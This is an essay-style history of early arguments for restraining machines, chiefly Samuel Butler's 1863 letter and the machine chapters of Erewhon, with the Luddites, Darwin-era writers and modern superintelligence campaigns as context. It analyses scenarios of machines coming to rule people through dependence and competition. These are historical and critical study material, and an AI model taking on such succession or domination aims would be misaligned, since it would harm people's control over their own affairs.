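# Early arguments for restraining machines, from Samuel Butler to the campaigns against superintelligence

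## What restraint meant, and what came before 1863

Advocates of restraining machines argue that people should limit the making, improvement or use of machines, which might otherwise come to rule them. Histories of the subject usually begin with a letter from the English writer Samuel Butler to a New Zealand newspaper in June 1863. The most recent arguments come from campaigns to pause or ban work towards superintelligence, the current term for AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks.

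Machine domination is a state in which machines, not people, decide what happens to people. It can come by force, as in Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), where factory-made robots rise against their makers. It can also come without violence, as in E. M. Forster's story *The Machine Stops* (1909), where people live underground while a global Machine meets all their bodily needs, and disaster follows when its repair apparatus fails. *Past Visions of Artificial Futures* (Taylor and Dorin, 2018) places Forster's story in a line of such fictions. The story illustrates the dependence argument, the claim that people lose control by coming to need machines too much to give them up.

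Restraint means any deliberate limit on making, improving or using machines. Prohibition is a rule against making or keeping a kind of machine, and it applies even to people who oppose it. Relinquishment, a word the American computer scientist Bill Joy used in 2000, means voluntarily giving up a line of research or technology because of what it could lead to.

Restraint has taken six main forms. One is to destroy existing machines, and Butler's letter called for destroying all of them. Another is to forbid new ones. Smithsonian magazine's *What the Luddites Really Fought Against* recounts how Elizabeth I refused William Lee a patent on the stocking frame, a knitting machine, because she feared it would displace hand-knitters. Her refusal came close to a ban, but it only denied Lee an exclusive right, and a large industry later grew up around his frame. A third form is for those who know how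 to make a machine to withhold that knowledge. In *R.U.R.*, the formula for the robots' living material is kept in a safe, out of reach of competitors and robots.

Built-in limits are restraints placed in a machine's design or aims, so that people can still make and use it. In 1959 the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote that the important thing would be to give machines "the aim of serving human beings" (reprinted in Muehlhauser 2012, *AI Risk & Opportunity*). A public authority may also decide which machines can run, and in 1812 English knitters claimed that a royal charter had given their trade this power. Finally, a maker can refuse to go on. In Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, Victor Frankenstein stops work on a female companion for his creature when he pictures their children as "a race of devils" that might endanger the human species. Few of these forms of restraint work well alone. Destroying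 machines without banning them works only until somebody rebuilds them, and one maker's refusal achieves little if another takes up the work.

We can compare proposals this different by asking five questions. What does the author fear? Which machines, or which uses of them, does the restraint cover? Does it apply before a machine exists, after the machine has done harm, or once the machine crosses a measurable threshold, such as its age or the computing power used to train it? Who enforces the restraint? What losses does it cause, and who bears them?

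### The Luddites

People broke machines long before anyone feared that machines might rule. According to The National Archives' *The proclamation of Ned Ludd*, the practice in England goes back to the second half of the seventeenth century. It reached its height with the Luddites, textile workers who destroyed machinery between 1811 and 1816 in the name of an invented leader, Ned Ludd. Their own papers give fairly precise answers to the five questions.

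On 1 January 1812, in *A Luddite Manifesto in Nottinghamshire, 1812*, the framework knitters said they feared the "utter ruin of our trade" through dishonest manufacture. They condemned frames that made certain inferior goods, frames whose owners paid less than the prices agreed in 1809 and 1810, and frames whose workmen were paid in anything but coin of the realm. The manifesto did not condemn frames that made sound work at the agreed price. The knitters planned to enforce these rules themselves. They cited a charter of Charles II that, as they read it, empowered them to destroy frames used fraudulently, and they declared void a later Act of Parliament that made it a felony to break into a building and smash frames.

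Machine-breaking and the response to it harmed many people besides the owners. Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime, and the authorities hanged 17 men after a special commission at York in January 1813. In a letter of 6 February 1812, included in The National Archives' *Why did the Luddites protest?*, a Nottingham magistrate reported that moving frames out of the villages for safekeeping would leave some country people without the means to work.

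The same magistrate said the breakers' main motive was resentment of hosiers who paid "the under-price", though he added that they also attacked frames built wider than the old ones, and that he could trace no motive for some attacks. A reward poster from that winter lists five frames broken at Lenton, near Nottingham, all working at the full price. In Yorkshire the objection went further. In March 1812, some thirty men with blackened faces entered a cloth-dresser's house at Linthwaite, broke ten pairs of shears and a brushing machine, and threatened to blow up the premises if they came back and found any machinery set up. Kevin Binfield, who edited the Luddites' writings, told Smithsonian magazine that they "were totally fine with machines", which fits the Nottinghamshire declaration well but is hard to reconcile with the Linthwaite raid.

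Neither county, however, offers an example of people fearing that machines would rule them. The Yorkshire men wanted to be rid of machines that took their work. They were mostly skilled men defending a protected position. Richard Jones, whose research the University of Cambridge (2012) reported, calls them "elite craftspeople" and puts their number at no more than a couple of thousand in an industry of a million. They came closest to fearing dependence in a complaint that Origins' *The Fourth Industrial Revolution and the Ghosts of Ned Ludd* attributes to them, that the new equipment reduced skilled labour to "servile dependence on machines". Even then, they resented the power of employers, who still made the decisions when they used machines to cut wages. Brian Merchant, a journalist and historian of the movement, says in National Geographic's *Before AI skeptics, Luddites raged against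 the machine … literally* that factory work would leave them "subservient to bosses".

In 1829 the Scottish essayist Thomas Carlyle accepted that industry had left people better fed, clothed and housed, but he thought that they were growing mechanical "in head and in heart, as well as in hand". He feared that people would come to resemble machines, which is different from fearing that they would have to obey machines.

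### Machines that make machines, and evolution

People have to make every new copy of a machine that cannot reproduce, and they can stop. Before anyone could describe machines as the successors of humankind, someone had to combine the idea that machines might make machines with the idea that whatever reproduces may change, over many generations, into something more capable.

The first idea began as a joke. In 1683 the French writer Bernard Le Bovier de Fontenelle asked why, if beasts are machines, two dogs can produce a third while two watches can lie side by side all their lives without producing another. *Animals and Machines*, a chapter of Taylor and Dorin's 2020 book *Rise of the Self-Replicators*, traces the idea from Fontenelle to the clergyman William Paley, who in 1802 imagined a watch that contained the moulds and tools to build another like itself. Paley wanted to show that even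 such a watch must have had a designer. His argument assumed exact copies, so later watches would be no better than the first.

Industry made the idea less fanciful. In 1833 John Adolphus Etzler, a German-born inventor, promised a world without labour in which the first machines would make all the rest. Taylor (2023), in *An Afterword to Rise of the Self-Replicators*, reports that Etzler based his finances on a tenfold increase in machines every year, which would turn one machine into a million in six years. Etzler, who was selling shares, saw no threat in this growth.

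Benjamin Disraeli, the future prime minister, visited Manchester in 1843 and sent the young hero of his novel *Coningsby* (1844) there to see the mills. "The mystery of mysteries is to view machines making machines," the narrator remarks, adding that the sight fills the mind with "curious, and even awful, speculation". Coningsby himself dreams of "cities peopled with machines". Disraeli took the speculation no further. According to The Victorian Web, the novel's answer to Manchester is a better class of mill owner, who builds schools, churches and ventilated cottages for his workers. This would improve relations between owners and workers without restraining the machines.

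Three years later R. Thornton, an American religious editor, went further than Disraeli. Writing about a new calculating machine, he complained of the harm it would do in schools, then wondered whether such machines might one day "think of a plan to remedy all their own defects" (quoted in Wikipedia's *Technological singularity*). He made the remark in passing and did not explain how this could happen.

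Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* (1859) described a mechanism by which plants and animals evolve. Offspring differ slightly from their parents and pass on their differences. Those better suited to their circumstances leave more descendants, so small advantages accumulate without anyone planning the result. In July 1860, Darwin's American friend Asa Gray applied the idea to technology. If boats could breed, he wrote, their variations would pass to their descendants, people would choose the best for each use, and the original boat would branch into distinct kinds while the intermediate forms died out. Taylor and Dorin (2020) think, in *Babbage Meets Darwin*, that this may be the first published analogy of its kind. Gray meant only to explain Darwin to magazine readers, and his breeding boats were hypothetical, but Disraeli had already seen something close to machine reproduction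 in Manchester.

The ideas of machine reproduction and natural selection are each harmless alone. Machines that copy themselves exactly only become more numerous, and natural selection cannot act on things that leave no offspring. Together, the two ideas imply that a line of machines could improve until it surpasses its makers.

The fear that humans might be succeeded predates Darwin. Victor Frankenstein fears this in Mary Shelley's 1818 novel, but his creatures would breed as people do, and he can prevent the danger by stopping his work. No one person can stop gradual improvement spread over thousands of workshops, which makes restraint much harder. Butler combined the ideas of succession and gradual improvement in 1863, less than four years after Darwin's book appeared.

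### Influence and resemblance

Once the two ideas were in print, similar arguments appeared in several places. Influence is documented only where a citation or an author's own statement establishes it, and any other similarity, however close, is only resemblance. The distinction affects how much the number of authors matters. Ten authors who took their argument from Butler would only be repeating his. If they reached it separately, the reasoning must at least be easy to arrive at, though that would not prove it sound.

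Forster acknowledged Butler's influence in an essay, and Alan Turing referred to Butler by name in 1951. Whether Butler influenced George Eliot is far less certain. The last book she finished, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), has a chapter in which machines come to repair and reproduce themselves while people decay and vanish, and Butler believed that she had "cribbed" it from his novel *Erewhon*. *Babbage Meets Darwin* sets out the evidence on both sides. Eliot had read Darwin within days of publication, and her partner, George Henry Lewes, was writing on whether animals are machines, so she could have reached the idea without Butler. But she also liked to allude to other books in her own, so she may have had *Erewhon* in mind. Her narrator accounts for such ideas by saying that they "seem to be flying around in the air with other germs".

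In a paper he gave to a Cambridge discussion club in about 1867, the economist Alfred Marshall described a machine that could learn and make others like itself, with natural selection acting on its descendants. The paper was not published until 1994, so anyone outside a small circle who wrote something similar before then almost certainly did not get the idea from Marshall.

Popular accounts often claim that one writer influenced another without giving evidence. In *History of AI Risk Thought*, pedrochaves writes that science fiction writers, including Čapek, "picked up" Butler's idea, but gives no citation or remark by Čapek to support this. Repetition can also make a poorly sourced story seem reliable. Several recent works say that Queen Christina of Sweden told Descartes she had never seen her watch give birth to baby watches. Taylor and Dorin searched for the source and asked specialists,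 but found nothing earlier than a Spanish text of 1924. A subtler error is to read an old author as if they were addressing a modern question. Seth Bullock, who has written on the computing pioneer Charles Babbage, warns that modern perspectives distort what past authors meant and how their works related to one another.

Two histories first brought much of this material together. Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk, posted his timeline, *AI Risk & Opportunity*, online on 31 March 2012. It runs from 1863 to 1993 and records when each new idea about AI as a possible catastrophe first appeared. It is especially valuable because it quotes the originals. But it mentions only *Erewhon* between Butler and *R.U.R.*, and leaves out Disraeli, Eliot, Forster and the mathematician Norbert Wiener. The order of its entries is also not evidence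 that each author had read the one before.

Taylor and Dorin, who work on artificial life, filled much of the gap in 2018. Their subject is machines that reproduce and evolve, so they leave out warnings about machines that do neither. Their survey stops in the 1950s, and they searched mainly in English. Taylor's 2023 afterword adds a Hungarian novel they had missed, Frigyes Karinthy's *Voyage to Faremido* (1916), published four years before *R.U.R.*, in which machines build their own kind in a factory. Taylor and Dorin also report little about control. Among the early authors they survey, they find that only Čapek seriously considered whether people might govern the machines' reproduction, while Butler and the physicist J. D. Bernal thought this would probably require giving up technology altogether.

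## Samuel Butler's argument that machines would come to rule, 1863 to 1872

Samuel Butler was a sheep farmer in the mountains of New Zealand's South Island when he began writing about machines. In *Unconscious Memory* (1880), he recalled living eighteen miles from the nearest neighbour and three days' ride from a bookshop when he became an admirer of Darwin. In December 1862 he explained natural selection in a dialogue for The Press, a Christchurch newspaper. Darwin saw a copy and tried to persuade an English editor to reprint it, praising "so clear and accurate a view" of his theory. *Canterbury Pieces* (1914), a posthumous collection of Butler's New Zealand journalism, includes the dialogue, Darwin's note and the letter in which Butler applied the theory to machines.

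### The letter of 1863

Butler published "Darwin Among the Machines" in The Press on 13 June 1863, under the name "Cellarius". He began by claiming that plant life had developed from the mineral world, that animal life had followed, and that a mechanical kingdom had now appeared. He traced its descent from the lever to the engines of the Great Eastern, a giant steamship, and remarked that animals and plants had advanced slowly by comparison.

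Butler thought that "subservience to the use of man" played the role among machines that natural selection plays among living things. People copy the machines that serve them best and let the others disappear. He suggested that watches might one day replace clocks in this way, though watches are much smaller.

He then asked what kind of creature would succeed humankind "in the supremacy of the earth", and answered that people were making it themselves. Every day they gave machines more of a "self-regulating, self-acting power", which would do for machines what intellect had done for people. Machines would eventually surpass people in strength and even in self-control, since they would feel no jealousy, avarice or ambition. People would be to machines what horses and dogs are to people.

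Butler thought this might be a comfortable life. People mostly treat their livestock well because they need it, and machines would need people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. He wrote that this last task would "remain always in our hands", but conceded a few sentences later that machines might in time develop reproductive organs of their own. Taylor and Dorin note that people could expect good care only while machines still relied on them.

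The letter closes with a call to destroy every machine. To anyone who thought that impossible, Butler replied that being unable to do it would prove that "our servitude has commenced in good earnest". This is the shortest form of the dependence argument, and it is too easy, because Butler treats any need for machines as proof that they already rule.

### The reasoning of "The Book of the Machines"

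Butler enlarged the letter for a London paper, The Reasoner, in 1865, and rewrote it again for his satirical novel *Erewhon* (1872, revised 1901). The novel attributes the argument to a philosopher in an imaginary country, whose treatise once persuaded his fellow citizens to ban most of their machinery. An English traveller translates extracts and leaves out whatever he finds too obscure. Butler called the theory "obviously absurd" in a letter to Darwin in May 1872, but readers can still test each step of the argument.

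The philosopher begins with the earth as a hot, lifeless ball. Anyone ignorant of science who saw it then would have said that consciousness could never arise there, yet it did. He sees no reason why a new kind of mind could not also arise, as foreign to people as the animal mind is to plants. He admits that machines have little consciousness now, but says the same is true of molluscs.

To support this he describes a plant that closes on a fly but ignores a drop of rain, and a potato that sends its shoots across a dark cellar towards the window. If such behaviour involves some consciousness, the more advanced machines may already have the beginnings of it. If it involves none, conscious human beings are descended from things that had none, and conscious machines could descend from unconscious ones in the same way.

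This reasoning is sound, but it shows only that machine minds are possible. The argument that machines are dangerous may not depend on their having minds. *Babbage Meets Darwin* describes George Eliot's 1879 chapter as one in which machines supersede people without being conscious. Butler's phrase about self-acting power, which he reused in the novel, does not imply consciousness either.

The philosopher is not afraid of any existing machine, only of "the extraordinary rapidity" with which machines are changing. He supposes that conscious beings have existed for twenty million years, and notes that machines have made enormous strides in the last thousand and that the world may last another twenty million. He does not expect human abilities to keep pace, since he thinks it improbable that children will ever pick up the differential calculus from their nurses as they now pick up speech. He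 also answers those who think the steam engine has little room left for improvement. The piston and cylinder may well stay as they are while the rest of the machine changes beyond recognition, he replies, just as people and many lower animals all have hearts and eyes despite their other differences.

This extrapolation has two gaps. Fast improvement in the past does not guarantee more of it, and the improvement may not be of a kind that would help a machine to rule. A better watch keeps better time, but it is not obvious how any number of such improvements would give it aims. The philosopher's more suitable examples are steam engines that oil themselves, indicate what they need and control their own power with a governor. Each of these functions replaces a small decision that an attendant would otherwise make.

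Opponents object that machines cannot reproduce, because people make them. The philosopher answers that red clover cannot reproduce without the bumblebee, yet nobody denies that clover has a reproductive system. The bee is part of that system, and people may be part of the machines' reproductive system in the same way. When someone points out that no thimble ever made a thimble, he replies that a butterfly doesn't directly produce another butterfly either, since its eggs must first become caterpillars and then chrysalises. He also denies that an engine must have an engine as its parent. He argues that a complicated machine is "a city or society" and that separate machines breed each of its parts.

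Allen (2023), in *Samuel Butler's Contributions to Biological Philosophy*, calls the comparison with clover "a beautiful rebuttal". The comparison refutes the idea that machines cannot evolve unless each one copies itself. But engineers know what they are building and could agree not to build it, whereas a bee does not know that it is helping clover to breed and cannot decide to stop. The philosopher still has to explain why engineers would carry on.

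Butler attributes the rise of machines to rivalry between people. Animals improve, he argues, because they struggle with one another and the weaker die. Machines cannot struggle, so they "have got man to do their struggling for them". Anyone who neglects machinery, or makes do with inferior machines, falls behind and will be "made uncomfortable in a variety of ways, and perhaps die".

The philosopher's argument is stronger without his suggestion here that machines are scheming. Manufacturers don't have to want machines to rule, or even think about the question. If each fears a competitor with a better engine, together they will improve engines faster than any of them intended. This also explains why someone who sees the danger achieves so little alone. If he gives up his machines, he loses all their benefits while everybody else's machines go on improving.

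The philosopher also does not expect a moment at which people would naturally resist, because "the servant glides by imperceptible approaches into the master". He lists the stokers, colliers, coal merchants and ships' crews who already work to keep engines fuelled, and suspects that more people tend machinery than tend other people. He also notices that while spades and ploughs were powered by food that men and horses had eaten, steam engines have "stomachs of their own".

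### Six weeks without machines

The philosopher supports the dependence argument with a thought experiment. He imagines that every machine vanishes at once, leaving "not a knife nor lever nor rag of clothing", that all machine-made food disappears, and that people lose all knowledge of mechanical laws, so they cannot make replacements. The human race, he says, would be extinct in six weeks. A few individuals might linger, but within a year or two even they would be "worse than monkeys".

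Nobody can check the figure of six weeks, but it is hard to deny that people need tools of some kind to live. Butler had made a similar point in 1865, when he wrote that, as far as anyone could tell, for millions of years no race of people had been without tools. But a need that old is poor evidence that people have recently begun to lose control, because if it amounts to servitude, they were slaves to knives and clothing long before the steam engine.

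The experiment also removes too much at once. It takes away knowledge as well as machines, and much of the disaster comes from losing the knowledge, since survivors who remembered how to make a knife could begin again. And losing every machine is very different from losing any particular one. The philosopher sees this and concludes that people cannot abolish machinery altogether but should destroy as much of it as they can spare. But people do not depend on machines they can spare, so the experiment gives no reason to think those machines have any power over them.

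Butler gives a better example with steam, where he removes one recent machine and leaves people their knowledge and their other tools. He says the population grew because people could rely on steam power. If it suddenly stopped, they would not return to the life they had before it. It would be as though the population had doubled with no extra food, and he predicts "a general break-up and time of anarchy". The example shows how a convenience can become a necessity as people arrange their lives around it, which makes giving it up more painful the longer they wait. That is a reason to act early, if at all. But it does not show that people could never give up steam slowly while they found other ways to feed themselves.

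### From needing machines to obeying them

The weakest step in the treatise is the one from needing machines to being ruled by them. The philosopher says that machines are almost as necessary to civilisation as air is to the body, but people would die within minutes without air, and nobody thinks that air rules them. Machines also depend on people, so the same reasoning would make people the rulers of machines too. Butler wrote in his 1863 letter that if humankind disappeared, the machines would be as badly off as people would be without their animals, or worse off.

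The philosopher gives a reason for thinking of machines as masters. He says they serve only "on condition of being served", and break down or refuse to work if people fail to meet their terms. An engine has requirements, but so does a field, which yields nothing to a farmer who neglects it, and a farmer who manures a field is still following his own plans. Machines would rule only if they decided what happens to people, so the objection that they have no will deserves a serious answer.

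The philosopher replies that nothing in the world has a will of its own. What people do depends entirely on their constitution and on the influences acting on them. Two identical cowards given the same fright would run away in the same way, even a thousand years apart. A train driver stops his engine where other people have told him to, or where something blocks the line, even though he seems free to stop it whenever he pleases. He obeys his masters because they provide him with food and warmth, just as the engine works only when someone feeds it.

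This likens people to engines without showing that engines have people's abilities. Even if everything a driver and an engine do has a prior cause, the driver can cope with a situation that nobody foresaw, and the engine usually cannot. The philosopher concedes that an animal "has more provision for emergency than a machine", though he adds that machines are gaining more every day. This difference matters more than free will to the question of control, because as long as a machine can deal with only a few situations, whoever is minding it makes the decisions in all the others.

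The driver also raises a difficulty that the philosopher does not resolve, because he is carrying out his employers' wishes, not the engine's. The philosopher asks whether there is "no spontaneity on the part of those who drive the driver", but Butler has the traveller omit the answer on the grounds that it is obscure. The Luddites would have found the answer clear, since the stokers and colliers whom the philosopher describes as slaves of the engine were working for its owners. He never shows that the engines controlled the owners.

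He could reply that owners have no real choice either, since competition forces them to buy better machines. But then other owners constrain them, and the machines still decide nothing. People can be stuck in an arrangement that none of them chose without having a master. For machines to rule, they would have to make decisions that matter to people, and people would have to be unable to reverse those decisions. The dependence argument bears only on the second condition. The philosopher's only support for the first is his extrapolation from governors and self-oiling engines. The steam engines of 1872 gave little evidence that machines would make such decisions, but the claim is about what later machines would be able to do, and observation could support it.

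### Would it matter?

Some of the philosopher's opponents accept that machines will rule and see nothing to worry about. They expect machines to keep people as people keep domestic animals, strictly but kindly, because the machines will need servants. They say the change is at least ten thousand years away and will come too gradually to shock anyone. They also argue that most people will accept any arrangement that brings better food and clothing at a lower price, and that it would be foolish to refuse such benefits merely because the machines gain more. Butler had written much of this himself as Cellarius, but here he attributes it to people his philosopher despises.

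The philosopher replies that he has "nothing in common" with his opponents. The idea that another race might surpass his own horrifies him as much as the idea that his remotest ancestors were anything but human. This is strange, because his argument about consciousness relied on evolution, and Butler, who accepted Darwin's account of human descent, can hardly have missed the irony. The philosopher also does not address his opponents' main claim, that people will be better off, and answers only that it would be degrading.

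The philosopher could have answered them better by pointing to their own promise that people will be happy "so long as" they remain profitable to the machines. He has spent three chapters arguing that machines are learning to feed and regulate themselves and may learn to reproduce, and each of these changes would make people less profitable to keep. He is equally brief with those who trust human moral influence to keep machines in order, saying without explanation that he would not "repose much trust in the moral sense of any machine". In his letter of 1863, Butler had credited the machines of the future with more self-control than people have.

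### Machines as limbs

Butler had published a rival view in The Press on 29 July 1865, after his return to England. He called the article "Lucubratio Ebria", roughly "drunken night-thoughts", and began by crediting it to a late glass of hot whisky. But in a letter reproduced by Darwin Online, he said he had been drinking tea and had written hardly a sentence of it "without deliberation".

The article calls it a mistake to "animalise" machines and expect them to triumph over people, and blames "a previous correspondent of this paper", who was Butler himself. Butler now argued that a machine is an extra limb. The first ape to carry a stick added to its own body, and people have done the same ever since. A pocket-book holds part of a man's memory, and a railway train is a "seven-leagued foot which five hundred may own at once". People are also "children of the plough, the spade, and the ship",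 because the tools they are born among shape what they can do and think.

In *Erewhon*, the only serious answer to the treatise comes from a second author, who argues that machines are extra limbs and calls man "a machinate mammal". If he is right, people can need machines without being ruled by them. People need their legs, but it would be odd to call them slaves to their legs, because a leg has no purposes of its own. The view also accounts for what Butler had said about selection in 1863. If machines survive by being useful to people, it is more natural to think of them as part of how people live than as a competing species.

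If machines are limbs, power also depends on who has the most of them. In 1865 Butler proposed measuring a rich man by the horse-power he could afford to set in motion. Such a man could go from New Zealand to England whenever he liked, while a poor man's legs kept him within narrow limits. Butler was joking about the respect people show to money, but he was also describing how machines give some people power over others. The treatise leaves this out because it treats humankind as a single party facing the machines.

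The defender of machines fears that they will reduce competition by making people's powers more equal. People with weak bodies would then survive and pass on the weakness, until the human body was a useless remnant attached to its equipment. *Babbage Meets Darwin* treats this as Butler's own warning, though in the novel it is given by the machines' only defender. He too expects people to become dependent on machines, but he thinks they will grow weak rather than be ruled by them.

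His comparison of machines to limbs works best for simple tools. A spade stops when the digger stops, but an engine with a governor corrects its own speed while nobody is watching. A train with five hundred passengers doesn't go wherever one of them would like, as a foot would. The more a machine does unattended, the less it resembles a limb, and those are the machines the treatise warns against.

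Allen doubts that the two Erewhonian writers really disagree, since neither draws a firm line between living things and machines. They do share that premise, but they disagree about the danger, because one believes that machines could come to have interests of their own and the other thinks only human interests are involved.

Butler came to prefer the second author's view. Allen traces it into Butler's later books on evolution, including *Life and Habit* (1878), which says that machines "are the manner in which man is varying at this moment". Butler recalled in 1880 that he had already thought this the best way of looking at machines when he was writing the novel. He said he gave it only a couple of pages there because he had lost his copy of the article and because "there was more amusement in the other view".

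## Butler's ban on machines, and whether he meant it

Butler proposed two different bans, nine years apart. In his newspaper letter of 1863, he wanted "war to the death" against machines at once. Every "well-wisher of his species" was to join in destroying them, without exceptions, until people had gone back to "the primeval condition of the race". He didn't mention a law, an authority to enforce one, or what people would lose. In *Erewhon*, his philosopher asks for much less. He wants the country to halt all mechanical progress but destroy only what it has invented in the last three hundred years.

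Butler's answer to anyone who called the first ban impossible was that people must already be slaves to their machines. This claim is hard to refute because almost anything people do fits it. People who keep their machines because they cannot live without them count as slaves, and so do people who keep them because they like them, though these are contented slaves. Only the destruction of every machine would count against the claim.

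The answer also treats unwillingness to give up machines as inability to do so. A town that votes to keep its railway still controls it. It would have lost some control if it voted to close the railway and then found that it could not. To make the claim testable, one would have to name a particular machine and ask whether people who had decided to give it up could do so, how long they would need and what they would lose. The philosopher in *Erewhon* comes closer to this, since he at least asks which machines people can spare.

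### The case for acting early

The philosopher can't call for destroying every machine, because in his own thought experiment people who lose them all die out within six weeks. The rest of his case depends on timing. He thinks the best machines now in use are to future ones what the early saurians were to man. Yet Butler has him call for destroying the more advanced machines already in use, "though it is admitted that they are in themselves harmless".

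A rule against new machines would stop the improvement he fears, so it is not obvious why anyone should destroy a harmless existing one. He says only that people must do so to check the movement while they still can. But his treatise supports two better reasons. First, machines make the parts of other machines, so a country that outlawed new engines but kept its best workshops could still build them. Second, as his example of steam shows, machines become harder to give up the longer people have relied on them.

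His opponents think a danger at least ten thousand years away is too remote to worry about. He doesn't answer them directly, but the same example suggests an answer. People had come to rely on steam engines while the engines were still, by his own account, harmless. If that is typical, people start to need a machine long before it could rule them, and by the time they see the danger they may depend on machines too much to stop using them. The chance to give machines up without much hardship might then last only a few generations, even if the danger is ten thousand years away.

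This is a serious argument, and the philosopher openly says that rebellion against the machines would cause "infinite suffering", which he elsewhere reduces to "much present suffering". He thinks the only alternative is for people to be gradually superseded. But the suffering is certain and would fall on people now alive, while their remote descendants would benefit only if his forecast is right.

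Acting early also means acting when people know least. The philosopher cannot say which machines will lead to a mechanical master, so he has to condemn three centuries of them. If people waited, they might learn that most of those machines would never lead to one, and could then give up far fewer. Whether it is better to act early depends on how fast people would learn this compared with how fast stopping would get harder, and he considers only the difficulty of stopping.

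### The mangle and the 271 years

The philosopher wants to destroy five hundred years' worth of inventions but settles for three hundred because he knows he must compromise. He warns that "less than this will be insufficient". The country then agrees on 271 years, so the ban is inadequate by his own standard.

Butler explains only the last of these figures, 271 years. The Erewhonians wrangled for several years over a kind of mangle, a laundry press that washerwomen used a great deal, before ruling it dangerous. The 271-year limit was just long enough to include it in the ban. The friends of machinery had saved everything invented in the 29 years before the cutoff.

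Age has advantages as a threshold. People can look up when a machine came into use, whereas they would have to guess what its descendants will become. Age also partly tracks the philosopher's worry about recent and rapid improvement, since a device that has changed little over centuries of use is unlikely to give rise to a master race of machines. The threshold probably also spares the machines people need most, because people lived with only those before the newer ones arrived.

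But a machine's age does not show how dangerous it is. Nobody in the novel explains how the mangle, a laundry press, could come to rule anyone, yet a limit based on age bans it along with the steam engine and would allow an old machine that regulated itself. The Erewhonians evidently noticed the problem, because they argued about whether the mangle was dangerous and then chose a number of years to match their decision. The limit is therefore a judgement about one machine, though it looks like a neutral fact about dates. Moving it by a few years would also have allowed or banned every other device of about the same age, which may be why the argument over so small an object lasted so long. Limits on the computing power used to train AI systems raise a similar difficulty, because they too use a measurable quantity in place of a danger that people cannot measure.

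The ban also forbade all further inventions and improvements. Without this rule, people could have started again from the machines they were allowed to keep. The Erewhonians treat illness as a crime, and their law deems anyone who invents something to have typhus fever, one of their gravest offences. They admit that this is a legal fiction.

### Civil war, and the long peace after it

The change made the country miserable, and a war followed between those who wanted their machines back and those who didn't, whom Butler calls machinists and anti-machinists. It lasted many years and is said to have killed or driven off half the population, far more harm than any machine had done the Erewhonians. The machinists nearly won, but the anti-machinists defeated them and wiped out every trace of opposition.

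The anti-machinists also broke their own rule to enforce it. Their Professors of Inconsistency and Evasion insisted that they use every known improvement in the art of war, and the fighting led to several new weapons. The joke draws on the philosopher's earlier point in the treatise that whoever neglects machinery falls behind those who don't. An army that gave up good weapons on principle would have lost to the machinists.

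After their victory they wrecked the more complicated machines, burned the engineers' workshops and every treatise on mechanics, and believed they had removed the evil completely. But about two hundred years before the traveller's visit, when people no longer felt strongly about machines, scholars began hunting for fragments and hidden machines. They wrote countless treatises on how each one had worked, and put the pieces in museums, as English antiquaries do with flint arrowheads. Although the attempt to destroy the knowledge had failed, the ban survived because by then only "a lunatic" would have thought of bringing the machines back.

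The traveller learns about the ban by breaking it. A magistrate finds his watch, gives him a look of hatred and takes him to a room full of broken engines, where he sees a case of old watches and realises what he has done. His language teacher says that owning a watch is almost as bad as having typhus. Later he hears that such offences are now so rare that the law can be lenient with a stranger.

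By this time the Erewhonians live much as Europeans did in the twelfth or thirteenth century. They hunt with crossbows, and the traveller covers thirty-odd miles a day on horseback, partly along a road that was once a railway. The people he sees are healthy, good-looking and apparently well fed, but Erewhon imprisons the sick, so they may simply be out of sight. If Butler's picture is plausible, a ban mostly harms the generation that imposes it, and later generations hardly miss machines they have never had. This reverses the dependence argument, since people can grow used to living without machines as well as with them.

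The peace also depends on the mountains that separate Erewhon from countries that kept their machines. Erewhon has no contact with those countries until the traveller gets home and tries to raise money for a scheme to ship Erewhonians to the sugar plantations of Queensland as indentured labourers. Atmore's *Notes on the argument-structure of Samuel Butler's 'Book of the machines'* (2014) lists some of what makes such a scheme feasible, including steamships, telegraphs and rifles. The Erewhonians have no similar technology to help them resist. In arguing for the ban, the philosopher never considered what would happen if other countries did not join it.

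### Did Butler mean it?

Several reviewers thought the machine chapters made fun of Darwin. On 11 May 1872, about six weeks after *Erewhon* came out, Butler wrote to Darwin to deny it. He said he had first worked the idea up "for mere fun", "without a particle of serious meaning", and had then put it into the book to show how easily a little ingenuity and distortion can make an absurd claim plausible. His target was *The Analogy of Religion* (1736), in which the theologian Joseph Butler argued that anyone who accepts God as the author of nature should expect to find the same kinds of difficulty in scripture as in nature.

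This would make the treatise a parody of a way of reasoning. Atmore describes the pattern as inferring that two things alike in some respects are probably alike in others. The philosopher does this constantly, as when he moves from clover and bees to engines and engineers. He also contradicts himself, as Atmore points out, which would be careless in a sincere argument but suits a parody. At one point he writes as though an engine can choose not to work, and at another he maintains that nobody chooses anything.

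Butler gave Darwin three reasons for not explaining his purpose to readers. The book already contained as much unorthodox religion as he dared to publish, an explanation would have made the argument less plausible, and the chapters were more amusing without one. He compared the effect to that of advertisements that read "Where is Eliza?" to make people wonder. On this account, he wanted readers to be unsure, so their uncertainty is weak evidence that he had a serious purpose.

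His letter is not conclusive either, because he was apologising to a man he revered and had good reason to call the theory a joke, whatever he had once thought of it. But he gave much the same explanation in public. In the preface to the second edition, dated 9 June 1872, Butler denied any wish to laugh at Darwin and described the chapters as an example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He was surprised that no reviewer had guessed which book he had in mind, but he still would not name it.

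The novel gives the ban little support. The traveller speaks of the philosopher's "reasoning, or unreasoning", and in the revised edition of 1901 Butler has him call the Erewhonians "easily led by the nose" and say that they "cut their throats in the matter of machinery". In the same edition, a prophet once persuaded them that it was wicked to kill animals for food. They soon found excuses to get round the law. They claimed that sheep had run onto butchers' knives and, after a judge allowed killing in self-defence, that lambs had attacked their owners. A later philosopher argued that vegetables had rights too, and if the country had followed him everyone would have starved within a year. In each story a learned man uses logic to lead a trusting people towards ruin, and Butler seems to be mocking their respect for the logic.

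Some scholars still find a real worry in the machine chapters. Taylor and Dorin write that Butler wrestled with the subject for the rest of his career, and that by 1872 he "feared" the joint evolution of people and machines might harm people. But their evidence for this fear is what Butler's fictional philosopher says, and Butler may not have agreed with him.

Atmore is more cautious. He calls the novel a *jeu d'esprit*, or witty exercise, and leaves open how seriously Butler expected readers to take it. He examines the arguments on their merits and finds that some hold up. For instance, if sensation is nothing but physical activity in the brain, then a machine could in principle be conscious, a position now known as strong AI. Atmore remarks that materialists who dislike that conclusion must either find a flaw in the reasoning or, "like the Erewhonians", smash the machines.

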